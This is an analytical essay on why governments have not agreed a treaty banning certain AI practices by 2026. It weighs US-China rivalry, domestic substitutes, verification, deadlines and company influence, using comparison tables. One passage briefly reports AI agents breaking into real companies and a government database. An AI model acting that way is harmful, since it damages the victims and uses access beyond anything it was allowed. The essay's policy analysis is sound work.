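A government needs a treaty less if it can get some of the same protection in other ways. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry internationally because it could regulate at home if it chose. Consistent with this argument, the EU has banned several practices in its own market but shown little interest in banning them worldwide. Company policies, testing institutes and voluntary declarations also let governments respond to public concern without negotiating a prohibition.

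The argument is weaker for the United States, which has no federal law on frontier models that could serve as the substitute. Government review of new models under Trump's June order is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

National rules can also increase demand for a treaty. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978, and American producers later supported international controls that would also apply to their foreign competitors. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. AI developers that face strict rules at home may eventually want international rules that bind their foreign competitors.

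### A deadline too short for treaty-making

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gave governments just over 15 months to reach an agreement. Some treaties have taken less time, but others have taken much longer.

| Treaty | Talks began | Governments adopted the text | Time taken | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | After the Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | September 1986 | 5 months | October 1986 |
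| Ban on anti-personnel landmines | October 1996 | September 1997 | 11 months | March 1999 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | April 2022 | May 2024 | 25 months | Not yet |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | 12 years | April 1997 |

The two treaties that were agreed quickly avoided the hardest problems. The nuclear convention requires countries to report accidents that could affect their neighbours, but not to close any reactors. The landmine treaty went ahead without the largest military powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which those powers did join and which allows intrusive inspections, took twelve years to negotiate, so a comparable AI treaty was never likely by the end of 2026.

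But the organisers would have accepted a declaration that opened negotiations, and governments can agree on such a declaration in a few weeks. The deadline therefore explains why there is no treaty, but not why nobody has started to draft one. The later dates that governments and the UN have set do little to advance red lines, because neither the Manchester Compact nor the risk framework that Guterres requested for late 2027 contains any prohibitions so far.

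### Which explanations survive 2026

Two events in 2026 provide a rough test. AI agents broke into real companies and a government database, and the American and Chinese presidents reached understandings about AI despite their rivalry.

Wilkinson and colleagues predicted in March that rapid progress might become possible only after a crisis, when the harm from inaction had become too great to ignore. The break-ins brought AI to the Security Council and helped to produce three joint declarations, but no binding rule. They may have been too small to count as such a crisis, since no deaths are known to have resulted. But the prediction would be impossible to disprove if every incident that didn't lead to a treaty were dismissed as too small. Chernobyl was a far worse disaster, and the first treaty after it dealt with notifying other countries of accidents. The US-China channel for AI incidents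 is a similar response, but no treaty underpins it.

The understandings between Trump and Xi show that rivalry does not prevent every agreement, but they had very little substance. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the September summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Participants at a Brookings meeting in July had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues. The incident channel was cooperation of that kind, but the Assembly is still not known to have considered a prohibition.

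The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports them.

| Explanation | After the incidents | After the understandings | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US-China rivalry | Neither power accepted a costly limit | They agreed where little was at stake | Strong for costly limits, weak for cheap ones |
| 2. Substitutes | Governments turned to tests, reports and shutdown switches | They set up a channel instead of a limit | Moderate, because reluctance may have come first |
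| 3. Weak verification | Hidden development remains hard to detect | They agreed without any verification | Moderate for costly limits |
| 4. Company influence | Company heads asked for more rules | Little bearing | Good within countries, thin between them |
| 5. Priority for access | Several developing countries asked for tests | Little bearing | Moderate for the UN's agenda |
| 6. Consensus and crowded forums | Smaller groups acted alone but banned nothing | Two presidents needed nobody else's consent | Good for autonomous weapons, weak elsewhere |
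| 7. Short deadline | Governments still did not open treaty talks | The same | Good for a full treaty, weak for a start |
| 8. Vague lines | Investigators could describe the forbidden behaviour | The presidents left key terms undefined | Weak for narrow bans |

Rivalry between the United States and China is the main reason. The most important agreement would have to bind developers in both countries, and both governments have avoided limits that might weaken their position. Rivalry does not explain why there is no ban on AI help with biological weapons, since either country would give up very little by accepting one. A better explanation is that governments already have a treaty against the weapons themselves and promises from most leading developers, so none has seen enough need to sponsor another rule.

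Present evidence cannot separate some of these causes. Rivalry and company influence often produce the same argument. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists helped reverse a push for regulation in Congress by warning that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. A senator who repeats the warning may fear China, want to please the industry, or both. It is equally hard to tell whether a government refuses inspections because it distrusts its rival or because it never wanted the limit that the inspections would verify.

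A formal proposal would show more about why governments have not reached an agreement than further speeches would. Suppose one government proposed a ban on publicly available AI models that help with biological weapons, with compliance checked only by testing models already on sale. Other governments could not plausibly refuse on the grounds that rivals might cheat in secret data centres or that they themselves might fall behind in a race.
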